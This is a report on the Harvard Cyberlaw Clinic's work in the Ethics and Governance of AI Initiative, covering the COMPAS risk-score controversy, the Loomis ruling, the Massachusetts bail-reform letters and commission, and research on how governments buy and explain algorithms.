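# The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

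## The clinic, its host center and the new AI fund, 2016 to 2017

The Cyberlaw Clinic is a teaching program at Harvard Law School in which students, supervised by licensed lawyers, give free legal help on technology matters. It is part of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, a Harvard research center. In 2017 the center and the MIT Media Lab became the anchor institutions of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a research program and grant fund that ran until 2022. The initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, according to the Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022).

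Clinic staff and students worked on several parts of the initiative, including its work on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. However, the grants went to the center, and clinic lawyers often signed their work as individuals. A document with a clinic lawyer's name on it may be a clinic project, a center project or a joint letter among colleagues, so the name alone is not enough to credit the clinic with the results.

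### A law practice inside a research center

Students in a law school clinic learn by working for real clients. The students earn course credit, and the clients pay nothing. Jonathan Zittrain and Charles Nesson, who had founded its host center, started the Cyberlaw Clinic in the 1999–2000 academic year with a handful of students. According to the clinic's account twenty years later, large companies could already buy good advice on internet law, while many individuals, scholars and nonprofits could not. In 2019 the clinic had 61 students enrolled for credit and three summer interns. In the spring and fall, students also attend a seminar where they discuss their cases.

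The clinic's clients are mostly individuals, small startups, nonprofits and academics, with an occasional government body, according to Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20*. Students draft licenses and contracts, advise on privacy and copyright, and write amicus briefs, the arguments that outsiders to a lawsuit submit to a court.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Cyberlaw Clinic* page lists the clinic among the center's programs, but the clinic describes itself as working independently. It has sometimes acted as the center's lawyer. In 2022, for example, it filed a comment with the Federal Trade Commission on the center's behalf.

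### How risk assessment tools work

A risk assessment tool is a statistical instrument that scores how likely a person is to miss court or be arrested again. Its developer uses a database of past cases to find which facts about defendants correlated with which outcomes, then gives each fact a numerical weight. *Transparency and Fairness in Algorithms and Criminal Justice*, a 2020 presentation to the New Mexico Legislature, explains that this method assumes new defendants will have much the same outcomes as people with similar records. Most tools combine court records with a questionnaire. The Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky and Arizona use, relies on records alone, as The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained* notes.

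The tool at the center of the 2016 controversy was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe. It turns 137 items, some from criminal records and some from the defendant's answers, into scores from 1 to 10. Race is not among the items. But Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica for *Machine Bias* that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them reduces accuracy. Such items are proxy variables, which carry information about race into the score.

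### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published a check of the risk tool COMPAS, comparing its predictions with what happened to the people it scored. Few such checks existed. Two researchers who reviewed 19 risk tools in 2013 had found that in most cases only one or two American studies had examined a tool's validity, and that the tool's developers had often done those studies.

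ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters got the scores of all 18,610 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored at the pretrial stage, between arrest and trial, and matched names and birth dates to court and jail records. They defined recidivism as a new offense that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. For the main comparison, they treated scores of 5 to 10, those above "low", as higher risk and used the 7,214 people for whom they had two full years of records.

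| ProPublica's Broward County sample | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The disparities in the third and fourth rows made the headlines. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have received a lower-risk score. In the last row, by contrast, a higher-risk score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. COMPAS was also about equally accurate at ranking two defendants by risk, getting the order right about 62 percent of the time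 in either group.

Both findings can hold at once, and the arithmetic shows why. Write *p* for the share of a group that police arrest again, PPV for the share of higher-risk scores that prove right, and TPR for the share of rearrested people who had a higher-risk score. The false positive rate is then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

The first term is 1.06 for black defendants in the sample and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if PPV and TPR had been identical in the two groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Much of the gap therefore comes from the difference in rearrest rates, and a tool could remove it only by giving up equality on another measure. Whether COMPAS is biased depends on which kind of equality one thinks a court should give defendants. Rearrest rates may also be an inaccurate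 measure of crime. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who, writing about another tool, suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. ProPublica reported that COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly 61 percent of the time, a figure that covers only the higher-risk scores. In the same data, 65 percent of all scores were correct. ProPublica's 20 percent figure for violent crime is likewise the share of people flagged for violence whom police later arrested for it.

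The study covered one tool in one county, and it did not show that the scores changed judges' decisions. People with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, though ProPublica noted that they may also be poorer and less able to pay bond. The judge who handled most of Broward's release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The reporters did not analyze the separate COMPAS score for failure to appear, which is closest to the traditional purpose of bail.

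### The Loomis decision

Seven weeks later, on July 13, 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about sentencing rather than bail. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that officials prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment showing high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences came to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision. (ProPublica's story has eight and a half years in prison.)

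Loomis argued that using the score had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that the score described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

All seven justices ruled against Loomis. The court answered the secrecy objection by saying that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record in the COMPAS report and dispute the resulting score, even if he could not see how Northpointe had weighed them. It defended the use of gender on the grounds that men and women reoffend at different rates and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. In response to the point about groups, it limited how judges may use a score.

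One headline of that summer had secret algorithms getting "a Thumbs Up From the Wisconsin Supreme Court". Guo, Kehl and Kessler quote it in *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, a student paper from the center's Responsive Communities project, which was separate from the clinic. The headline leaves out most of the opinion. Under *Loomis* a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge, in writing, that:

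- Northpointe has not disclosed how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, for use in treatment, supervision and parole.

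The court cited ProPublica's results, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and said it was in no position to judge the reliability of any of the research. It made no finding that COMPAS was accurate. It also did not decide whether the scores discriminate unlawfully, because Loomis had brought no equal protection claim.

It is less clear how much the limits constrain judges. The trial judge had cited the score in open court and later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Supreme Court accepted this and let the sentence stand. A judge who mentions a high score and then lists other reasons has apparently complied, and a defendant has little way to show how much the score affected the sentence.

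Two justices wrote separately on related points. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, because the lawyers on both sides could answer few questions about how COMPAS works.

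### The fund and its first grants

On January 10, 2017, six months after *Loomis*, a group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund to bring law, the humanities and the social sciences into AI development. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each (Omidyar Network's launch release, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, 2017). Hoffman named criminal justice among the fields where AI makes decisions through data and code that "can be largely invisible".

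As fiscal sponsor, the Miami Foundation, which manages money for other charities, held the fund and handled its daily administration. The center and the Media Lab were to do much of the research, and they also joined the main donors on the governing board that distributed awards. The fund had no open call for applications, according to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*.

The fund's first grants, totaling $7.6 million, followed in July 2017. The two anchor institutions received $5.9 million for work on media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* reports only their combined total. Seven other organizations shared the remaining $1.7 million. Among them, AI Now in New York planned research on bias and data collection, and Access Now in Brussels was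 to work with regulators on Europe's new data protection law.

A month after the launch, the center's executive director, Urs Gasser, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the center was "less focused on the longer-term risks" of what he called "Big AI", meaning humanlike machines of the kind seen in films. His examples of nearer-term risks were court and bank algorithms that might treat minorities unfairly and social media systems that might spread false news.

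### The clinic's part

That agenda suited a legal practice, and the clinic's lawyers worked on several parts of it. The Cyberlaw Clinic's *Harvard Law Bulletin Highlights Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2018) describes how the work was divided. Christopher Bavitz, the clinic's managing director, and Kira Hessekiel led the center's research on how governments use algorithms. Mason Kortz and Jessica Fjeld worked on AI and the arts. Kendra Albert, a former student of the clinic, served as product counsel on several AI projects, advising the teams as they built them. Vivek Krishnamurthy and Hannah Hilligoss led the center's work on AI and human rights.

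Students helped with an open letter to Massachusetts legislators on pretrial risk scores and advised the developer of an art-generating system in license negotiations. They also gave legal support to teams in Assembly, a program the center and the Media Lab ran together.

Accounts differ on whether the criminal justice work belonged to the clinic or the center. Harvard Law School later wrote that the clinic "formed the Algorithms and Justice track" of the initiative, but in 2018 the clinic described the research on government algorithms as the center's. Most likely, clinic lawyers led a center project. The available funding information doesn't settle the question, because the clinic acknowledges the fund's support on its page *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms, and Machine Learning* without giving an amount, and no separate budget for the clinic has been found.

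An early product of the criminal justice work was a blog post about a bail case that did not involve an algorithm. In August 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts ordered a new bail decision for Jahmal Brangan, who had spent more than three and a half years in jail because he could not pay bail of $20,000 or more. The court faulted the earlier decision partly for confusing whether Brangan was likely to flee with whether he was dangerous. Under the state's bail statute, only the risk of flight may affect the amount of bail.

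*MA SJC Ruling on Bail Instructive Re: Algorithms and Criminal Justice* (Bavitz, 2017) applied the ruling to software. A judge who uses a risk score has to know what it predicts, what data it uses, and at which stage of the decision the law allows the judge to consider it. A score that predicts new arrests, like the kind ProPublica had tested in Broward County, is relevant to whether a defendant is dangerous. A Massachusetts judge who raised bail because of such a score would be treating danger as a reason for higher bail, the mistake the court had just corrected.

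## The Massachusetts bail bill and the letters on risk scores, 2017 to 2019

In late October 2017, two months after the ruling in Brangan's case, the Massachusetts Senate passed S.2185, *An Act relative to criminal justice reform*, a long bill that would have brought risk assessment tools into the state's bail hearings. Some documents call it S.2200, the number the Senate gave the amended text when printing it.

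*An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) quoted the bill's clause on tools, under which the state's pretrial services would "create or choose" a tool to help judges decide whether to release or detain a defendant, if the legislature provided the money. One sentence addressed bias, requiring the state to test and validate the tool locally "to identify and eliminate unintended economic, race, gender or other bias." Senators also adopted two amendments on openness. One required the state to release aggregate pretrial data. The other made information about a tool, including its risk factors, its validation and any bias audits, a public record that defendants could demand as evidence, and Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin.

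### The letter of November 2017

The open letter went to legislators on November 9, 2017. Eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT, most of whom worked on the initiative, signed it "in our individual capacities". Neither the clinic nor the center signed as an organization. The signers included Bavitz of the clinic, Gasser and Zittrain of the center, and Joichi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab.

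The signatories did not oppose risk assessment tools outright, and accepted that "in some cases, and by some measures," they may do better than the status quo. But they objected that the Senate's plan was "cursory". They wanted the state to study the subject, ideally before legislators required any tool, or at the very least before the state built or bought one. The second option would have allowed the legislature to keep the requirement.

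The signatories named five areas for study, beginning with bias. They said the state should choose fairness criteria, write rules for proxy variables, and make sure the data behind a tool fit the local population. California was then considering a bill to remove housing and employment status from its tools, because both are strong proxies for race and class. Its counties already used different tools and would have had to change them. The signatories argued that Massachusetts could settle such questions before it had any tools to change.

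### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

The signatories also warned of "intrinsic tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy" that no tool could overcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, was among the papers they cited on bias. It proved a related but different result, that two kinds of fairness conflict with each other.

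One is predictive parity. A tool has it if, among the people it labels high risk, the same share in each group goes on to reoffend. The other is error rate balance, which means that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Chouldechova linked the two with the formula already applied to the Broward County data, where TPR stood for 1 − FNR:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

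As before, *p* is a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and PPV is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
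|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 800 |
| Labeled high risk | 400 | 200 |
| Labeled high risk and reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Labeled high risk and do not reoffend | 160 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 160 / 600 = 26.7% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who would not have reoffended are more than two and a half times as likely to receive it as their counterparts in group B. If a court held everyone labeled high risk for 30 extra days, people who would not have reoffended would lose an average of eight days in group A and three in group B.

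Suppose a designer lowers the tool's false positive rate in group A to 10 percent while keeping PPV at 0.6. The tool could then label only 150 people in that group high risk, 90 of them correctly. It would miss 310 of the 400 who reoffend, and the share of correct labels in the group would fall from 68 to 63 percent. So the change can reduce accuracy, as the signatories wrote, but the reduction comes from trying to meet one fairness criterion while keeping another. The two criteria conflict unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

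Chouldechova found the same pattern in the real data. Some critics of ProPublica's study thought its cutoff for "higher risk" was too low and preferred 7, but she still found a large imbalance in error rates at that cutoff. She also called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". If groups in Massachusetts have different rearrest rates, the state cannot "eliminate" bias in both senses at once. Somebody has to choose between them, and the Senate's single sentence on bias gave no guidance on who should do so or how.

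### Testing, using and buying a tool

The rest of the November letter was more practical. Barabas and colleagues asked for validation checks in each jurisdiction, comparing a tool's predictions with what later happened, such as reconvictions and missed hearings. They also wanted regular tests of error rates by race and gender, with access to the data and algorithms for researchers. An independent group, possibly a standing commission, would review the checks.

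The signatories pointed out that the line between "medium" and "high" risk is "a matter of policy, not math". A judge who sees only the label may give it more weight than the underlying score justifies. They therefore wanted continual training for everyone who used the scores, good records, and a common framework for turning a score into a decision. They also wanted an independent agency, separate from probation, to supervise people released before trial.

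They also asked that tools distinguish among the risks that a defendant will miss a hearing, flee the state or commit a new crime, which most pretrial tools did not do adequately. Someone likely to miss court because of mental illness needs a different response from someone likely to commit a violent crime. The *Brangan* ruling also gave this distinction legal force in Massachusetts.

Finally, the state had to decide whether to build a tool or buy one. The signatories compared the choice to electronic voting. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, many local governments bought voting machines from private companies. Nearly twenty years later, they wrote, many were stuck in bad contracts with a handful of vendors, some of which used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits. The governments found it hard to leave these contracts because of the money they had spent and the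 procedures they had set up. The signatories saw strong arguments for building risk tools publicly and sharing the results across jurisdictions. If the state bought a tool instead, they argued, it should make transparency and fairness procurement criteria alongside cost.

The analogy works well for secrecy and lock-in. It is less relevant to bias, since a publicly built tool would face the same arithmetic as a private one. Members of the group later studied how other states had handled such purchases, in the center paper *Assessing the Assessments* (Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, 2018).

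### The second letter and the 2018 law

By February 2018 a conference committee was reconciling the Senate's bill with one from the House. Both had provisions on risk tools, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators re* (2018). Ten researchers sent the legislature a second letter. Rivest and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who had signed in November, did not sign this one, while Mason Kortz of the clinic signed for the first time. The clinic counted Bavitz, Kortz and Kira Hessekiel as its own staff, and Cullen O'Keefe, a student in the clinic that spring, helped prepare the letter. The clinic nevertheless described it as sent on behalf of researchers at the center and the Media Lab.

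In November the signatories had been prepared to discuss how a mandate might work. In *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues took a firmer position. They wrote that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption", and called instead for study, reflection and the development of best practices. The tools were changing quickly, and researchers did not yet know enough about their effects. Institutional inertia might also make a tool hard to abandon once courts had started using it.

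The legislature passed the final law in April 2018, as chapter 69 of that year's acts. It did not require the use of a tool. Section 220 set up a commission to evaluate the bail system, including "the potential to use risk assessment factors" in decisions about release and bail. The law also added most of the *Brangan* ruling to the bail statute and provided for reminding defendants of their court dates.

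### The bail commission's advice

The Massachusetts special commission on bail met six times in 2019 and reported on December 31. In its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019), the commission concluded that it "does not recommend the use of risk assessment tools at this time."

The main reason was that Massachusetts did not seem to have the problem the tools are supposed to solve. States tend to adopt them when judges' decisions are inconsistent and many people are in jail awaiting trial. The failure-to-appear rate in Massachusetts was 12.6 percent in fiscal year 2018. In 2016, judges' decisions led to pretrial detention for about 9 percent of defendants, and 86 percent of those released attended every court date.

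The commission also objected to the tools themselves. Many rely on arrest data, which may contain bias, it said, citing ProPublica's study. Many commercial developers keep their methods secret, which makes a score hard for a defense lawyer to challenge and for a court system to correct. State law was also an obstacle, because common tools predict new arrests as well as missed hearings, and Massachusetts courts may not consider danger to the public when setting the amount of bail. A suitable tool would have had to predict only missed hearings.

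The legal point is the strongest of these. The figures on appearance are weaker evidence than the commission made them out to be. It inferred from them that judges "appear to be making good determinations", but a failure-to-appear rate covers only defendants who were released, so it cannot show whether the 9 percent in jail needed to be there. In the commission's own data, 19.1 percent of nonwhite defendants with bail set faced more than $5,000, compared with 11.3 percent of white defendants. A supporter of risk tools could reply that the tools are meant to reduce this kind of human inconsistency. The commission preferred better data and training on implicit bias.

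### Whether the letters changed the law

The legislature dropped the mandate and ordered a study, as the second letter had asked. It is much harder to show that the letters caused this, because the evidence comes from the grantees' own reports and no legislator is known to have cited either letter.

The best account from inside the negotiations points to other causes. State Senator William Brownsberger, who sat on the conference committee, explained the outcome in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package* (2017), a post he rewrote in April 2018. The Senate had started with a completely new "road map" for bail decisions, which then drew "a continuing drum beat of negative feedback" from people the senators had expected to support it. The senators came to see that the plan might encourage judges to impose many more conditions on people who had not been convicted of anything. They dropped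 it and worked within the existing statute, close to the House's version. Brownsberger mentions neither letter and gives no separate reason for abandoning the risk tool, which the senators may have dropped simply because it was part of the plan.

Other groups were lobbying on the same point. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that posts bail for poor defendants, listed the risk tool among its three main objections to the Senate bill. On January 29, 2018, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to the six members of the conference committee. Its *Recommendations to the Conference Committee on Criminal Justice Reform* (2018) urged them to "conduct extensive study" before requiring tools. In a footnote, the ACLU recommended the November letter as "a thoughtful treatment of these issues". This footnote is the clearest trace of the letter's influence. It put the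 researchers' argument before the conferees through an organization with a larger agenda and its own standing in the State House, though it is not known how many of the six read it.

The legislature also left the researchers' more detailed requests out of the final law, including one for an independent pretrial agency.

The link to the commission's report is also indirect. The two experts it names as presenters on risk tools, Colin Doyle of Harvard Law School and Gina Vincent of the University of Massachusetts Medical School, had signed neither letter. But Doyle wrote a post with two of the signatories, Barabas and Dinakar, titled *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, to publicize a statement by 27 researchers against pretrial tools. Zittrain was one of the 27, according to the Berkman Klein Center's page on the statement (2019). The researchers held that technical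 fixes could not solve the problems and recommended other reforms, a much harder line than that of the November 2017 letter. They submitted the statement to California, Los Angeles and Missouri, but Massachusetts is not on the list.

Opponents of the tools could influence the commission more directly. The ACLU was entitled to a seat and gave it to Atara Rich-Shea of the Massachusetts Bail Fund, who welcomed the advice against tools when GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, reported it. Four of the six conferees who had received the ACLU's letter were also members of the commission. The letters plausibly helped an argument that was already winning, but this evidence does not support the stronger claim that they changed the law.

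### A commission on government algorithms

On October 1, 2019, while the bail commission was still at work, Bavitz testified for two bills, H.2701 and S.1876, that would have created a broader state commission on the use of algorithms and AI in government decisions. Thirteen colleagues from the center's community joined the written testimony, again as individuals (Bavitz, 2019, *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government*). They included Kortz, Kendra Albert and Jessica Fjeld of the clinic.

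Bavitz called the bills an "important — indeed, necessary — step" toward protecting due process. He also foresaw a difficulty. The commission was supposed to study trade secret claims, but companies might use the same claims to withhold information from the commission itself. (The clinic's post on the hearing also passed on another witness's overstated claim that Loomis got six years in prison as the result of an algorithmic decision.)

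Massachusetts agencies were already using such tools outside the bail system. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *A Commission to Ensure Good Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave two examples, neither regulated by state law. The probation service required risk assessments for juveniles, and the Disabled Persons Protection Commission used one to identify people who might need services.

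The AI Now Institute, which had received one of the fund's first grants, joined other groups in warning that a commission without real powers might achieve little. New York City had set up a task force on automated decisions, but the mayor refused to make agencies cooperate with it. In its testimony at the same hearing (2019), AI Now therefore asked for a right of access to information about every system in use, with no exemptions, and for seats on the commission for community organizations. Boston's schools had run into trouble with algorithms for assigning pupils and setting start times, and the witnesses blamed a design process that had left out families' needs.

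A committee approved the House bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making* (2019), in December 2019 and combined it with its Senate companion, *An Act establishing a commission on transparency and use of artificial intelligence* (2019). The House bill reached the Ways and Means Committee, which reviews spending, in May 2020 and lapsed there when the session ended.

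Representative Sean Garballey tried again with *An Act establishing a commission on automated decision-making by government* (2021), which a committee replaced with a new draft in March 2022. A Senate version reached the Senate Ways and Means Committee in July, according to the tracking service BillTrack50. Neither bill became law. A 2023 bill of the same name went to the House Ways and Means Committee that September and expired there at the end of 2024.

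In 2023 the ACLU's Kade Crockford still described the state's automated tools as largely unknown and unregulated. In GBH's *Will Beacon Hill rein in AI* (2023), Crockford also said the state already used risk tools for decisions including pretrial detention. It is unclear which pretrial tool Crockford meant. The bail commission had advised against such tools in 2019, and the ACLU's testimony that year had listed them only as an idea under examination.

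By 2026 the debate in Massachusetts had moved on to generative AI. In February the state government launched an assistant based on ChatGPT, after a risk review and a privacy assessment (State House News Service, *AI Pace Raises Risk, Reward, Regulation Questions*, 2026). In May the legislature still had no comprehensive AI law, and S.2630, a bill with rules for developing and deploying AI models, had been in Senate Ways and Means since the previous October. By August lawmakers were seeking the strictest state-level AI safeguards in the country (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). They were still weighing new AI and data privacy legislation on October 20, when *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) described advocates' concerns about the security of the state's assistant.

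## Research on how governments buy, use and explain algorithms, 2017 to 2019

While Massachusetts debated its bail bill, several of the letters' signatories were studying government software more broadly in the Algorithms and Justice project. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* describes the project as "led by the HLS Cyberlaw Clinic", which suggests that clinic lawyers ran this center project. They mostly asked how governments could choose and supervise tools better. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, the other anchor institution, asked whether courts should use such tools to make predictions at all.

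### Four steps from design to impact

The team explained its approach in *Algorithms and Justice*, the Berkman Klein Center's mid-2018 review of the team's first year. The review divided the life of a government tool into four steps. A developer, often a private company, builds the tool. A government office buys or licenses it, officials use it in their work, and its use affects the people they govern.

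The first two steps raise legal questions about government contracting and the dealings between public officials and private developers. The use step raises questions of due process, which was the basis of Loomis's objection to his COMPAS score. The impact step raises questions of equal protection, the constitutional limit on unequal treatment by the state.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the three most common pretrial tools according to the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* (2023), can illustrate the sequence. During development, its designers chose to score the risk of a missed hearing separately from the risk of a new crime, and to add a flag for violence. These choices, made before any court adopted the tool, determine what a judge can learn from it.

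A county that adopts the PSA avoids the cost of building its own tool, but it may get a less accurate one. The American Jail Association warns of "predictive shrinkage", a loss of accuracy when a tool moves to a place with different laws, practices and people. The county therefore needs an agreement that provides for validating the tool on local cases.

Once the tool is in use, a defendant has to be able to contest the score. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin point out in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* (2019) that the PSA's items and scoring rules are public. A defense lawyer can therefore recalculate a PSA score by hand, which makes it easier to contest than Loomis's COMPAS score was. The judge must also respect any legal limits on a score's use, such as those that follow from *Brangan*.

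The county would judge the tool's impact by comparing detention and release for each racial group before and after adoption. A gap between the groups would be a reason to investigate, though under American constitutional law unequal results alone rarely prove an equal protection violation. A challenger normally has to show discriminatory intent, which is difficult when the tool has no item for race.

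### Why the team focused on the contract

The team had expected procurement to be important and was more confident of this by the end of the year, mainly because many of the ways to revise a tool or control its introduction depend on agreements that a government signs before anyone uses it. The researchers had also found that some of the most worrying programs had poorly defined goals and vague plans for measuring results. Officials can settle both in the contract. In the PSA example, the county could require a test on local cases within a year and decide in advance what error rates would make it stop using the tool.

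Procurement officers often had no guidance on any of this. The clinic's most direct response was a pocket guide to buying technology responsibly. Its students wrote the guide for police departments after a meeting the center held with the Stanford Criminal Justice Center. The team also considered technical standards for bias and explainability, and a rule against buying tools that fell short of them. But someone would have to audit and certify the tools, which the researchers expected to be especially hard with complex or secret systems.

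The argument from timing is sound, but the Berkman Klein Center's support for it came from conversations with officials, and the Center gave no case where a better contract had led to better decisions. A buyer's influence also depends on its alternatives, and a small county may have little power to change the terms of a finished product.

### The forum for state attorneys general

State attorneys general were another audience. They enforce consumer protection law and much of privacy law, but they generally lack the procedures that federal agencies use to collect public comments before making rules. James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine who directs Harvard's separate clinic for attorneys general, proposed a series of meetings with experts, which became the AGTech Forum, a center program that Bavitz led.

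By spring 2019, 36 attorneys general had sent lawyers to at least one of four forums, according to Harvard Law School's *The Law and the Digital World*. Two forums dealt with privacy and cybersecurity and two with AI. Grants helped pay for travel, and the organizers kept out lobbying by companies that the officials might later have to investigate.

At the first AI forum, in May 2018, officials worked through hypothetical cases and discussed with experts how their own work might have to change. Their *AGTech Forum Briefing Book* (Hessekiel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) covered the AI they were likely to encounter in consumer devices, courts, criminal forensics and systems bought by the state. Sara Cable, who directed data privacy and security for the Massachusetts attorney general, told Harvard Law School that the AI sessions had given her ideas for future action. "Algorithmic discrimination,"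 she said, "is an issue a state AG can do something about." The center now lists the forum as a past project, and nobody has traced an enforcement case to it.

### A database of risk tools

Officials and researchers also told the team that they needed basic facts about the tools already in use. The center began building a Risk Assessment Tool Database so people could compare the tools. The database would collect public information on each tool's design and use, along with court decisions and regulation. In most cases it would not provide access to the tool itself.

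The team planned to launch the database at the end of summer 2018. The center's *Algorithms and Justice* project page still describes it as in development and gives no launch date. It is unclear how many tools the database came to cover or whether anyone still maintains it.

Two advocacy groups, Movement Alliance Project and MediaJustice, built *Mapping Pretrial Injustice* for organizers who want fewer people in jail before trial. Unlike the center's database, which is organized by tool, this one is organized by jurisdiction. It covers more than 300 jurisdictions and records which tool each uses, who developed it, which factors it weighs and how it defines recidivism. The groups interviewed local officials, emailed more than 530 people in county and state governments, and filled gaps from public documents.

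The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports that the database covers 46 states, the District of Columbia and more than 1,000 counties. A single statewide entry can cover many counties, which probably explains the difference from 300. This is the best available indication of how widely courts use pretrial tools, but it is several years old. Some places have since dropped reforms built around the tools, and the current number could be higher or lower.

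The groups' conclusion about results needs more caution, because few of the jurisdictions monitor them. MediaJustice says the database shows little evidence that the tools reduce detention or eliminate racial disparities, but without monitoring, such evidence would probably be scarce whether or not the tools work.

### What counts as an explanation

Even a well-informed buyer can end up with a tool that nobody in the courtroom understands. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem. It was written by a working group at the center, made up of ten people from law, computer science and cognitive science. The paper is the center's work, though one of its two lead authors, Kortz, came from the clinic. The other, Finale Doshi-Velez, is a Harvard computer scientist.

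They defined an explanation as a description, understandable to a person, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A description of how the system works in general would not qualify. An explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

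Explanations take time and money, and the law does not always require them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that people generally expect an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when it would be useful to know whether the decision was wrong, and when there is reason to suspect it was. American courts apply similar tests before they require a civil defendant to answer a complaint.

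Legal requirements to explain a decision vary widely. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. A manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a badly designed product regardless of its reasons for the design. In employment and housing cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race can be enough to make the decision-maker explain it.

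### Explaining a refused loan

The paper's central technical claim is that a company can explain a decision without revealing its code. For example, a lender's system might refuse an applicant with an income of $42,000 and two late payments. A tester could then rerun the application several times, changing one item each time.

| Invented loan application | Decision |
|---|---|
| As submitted | Refused |
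| Income raised to $50,000 | Approved |
| Late payments reduced to none | Refused |
| Recorded race changed | Refused |
| Postal code changed | Approved |

Income made the difference in this case, and the late payments alone did not. If the applicant's income rises to $50,000 and nothing else changes, the applicant can reasonably expect approval. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this property counterfactual faithfulness. They expect it to hold only for similar cases, so the result is of little use in predicting the decision for an applicant with ten times the income.

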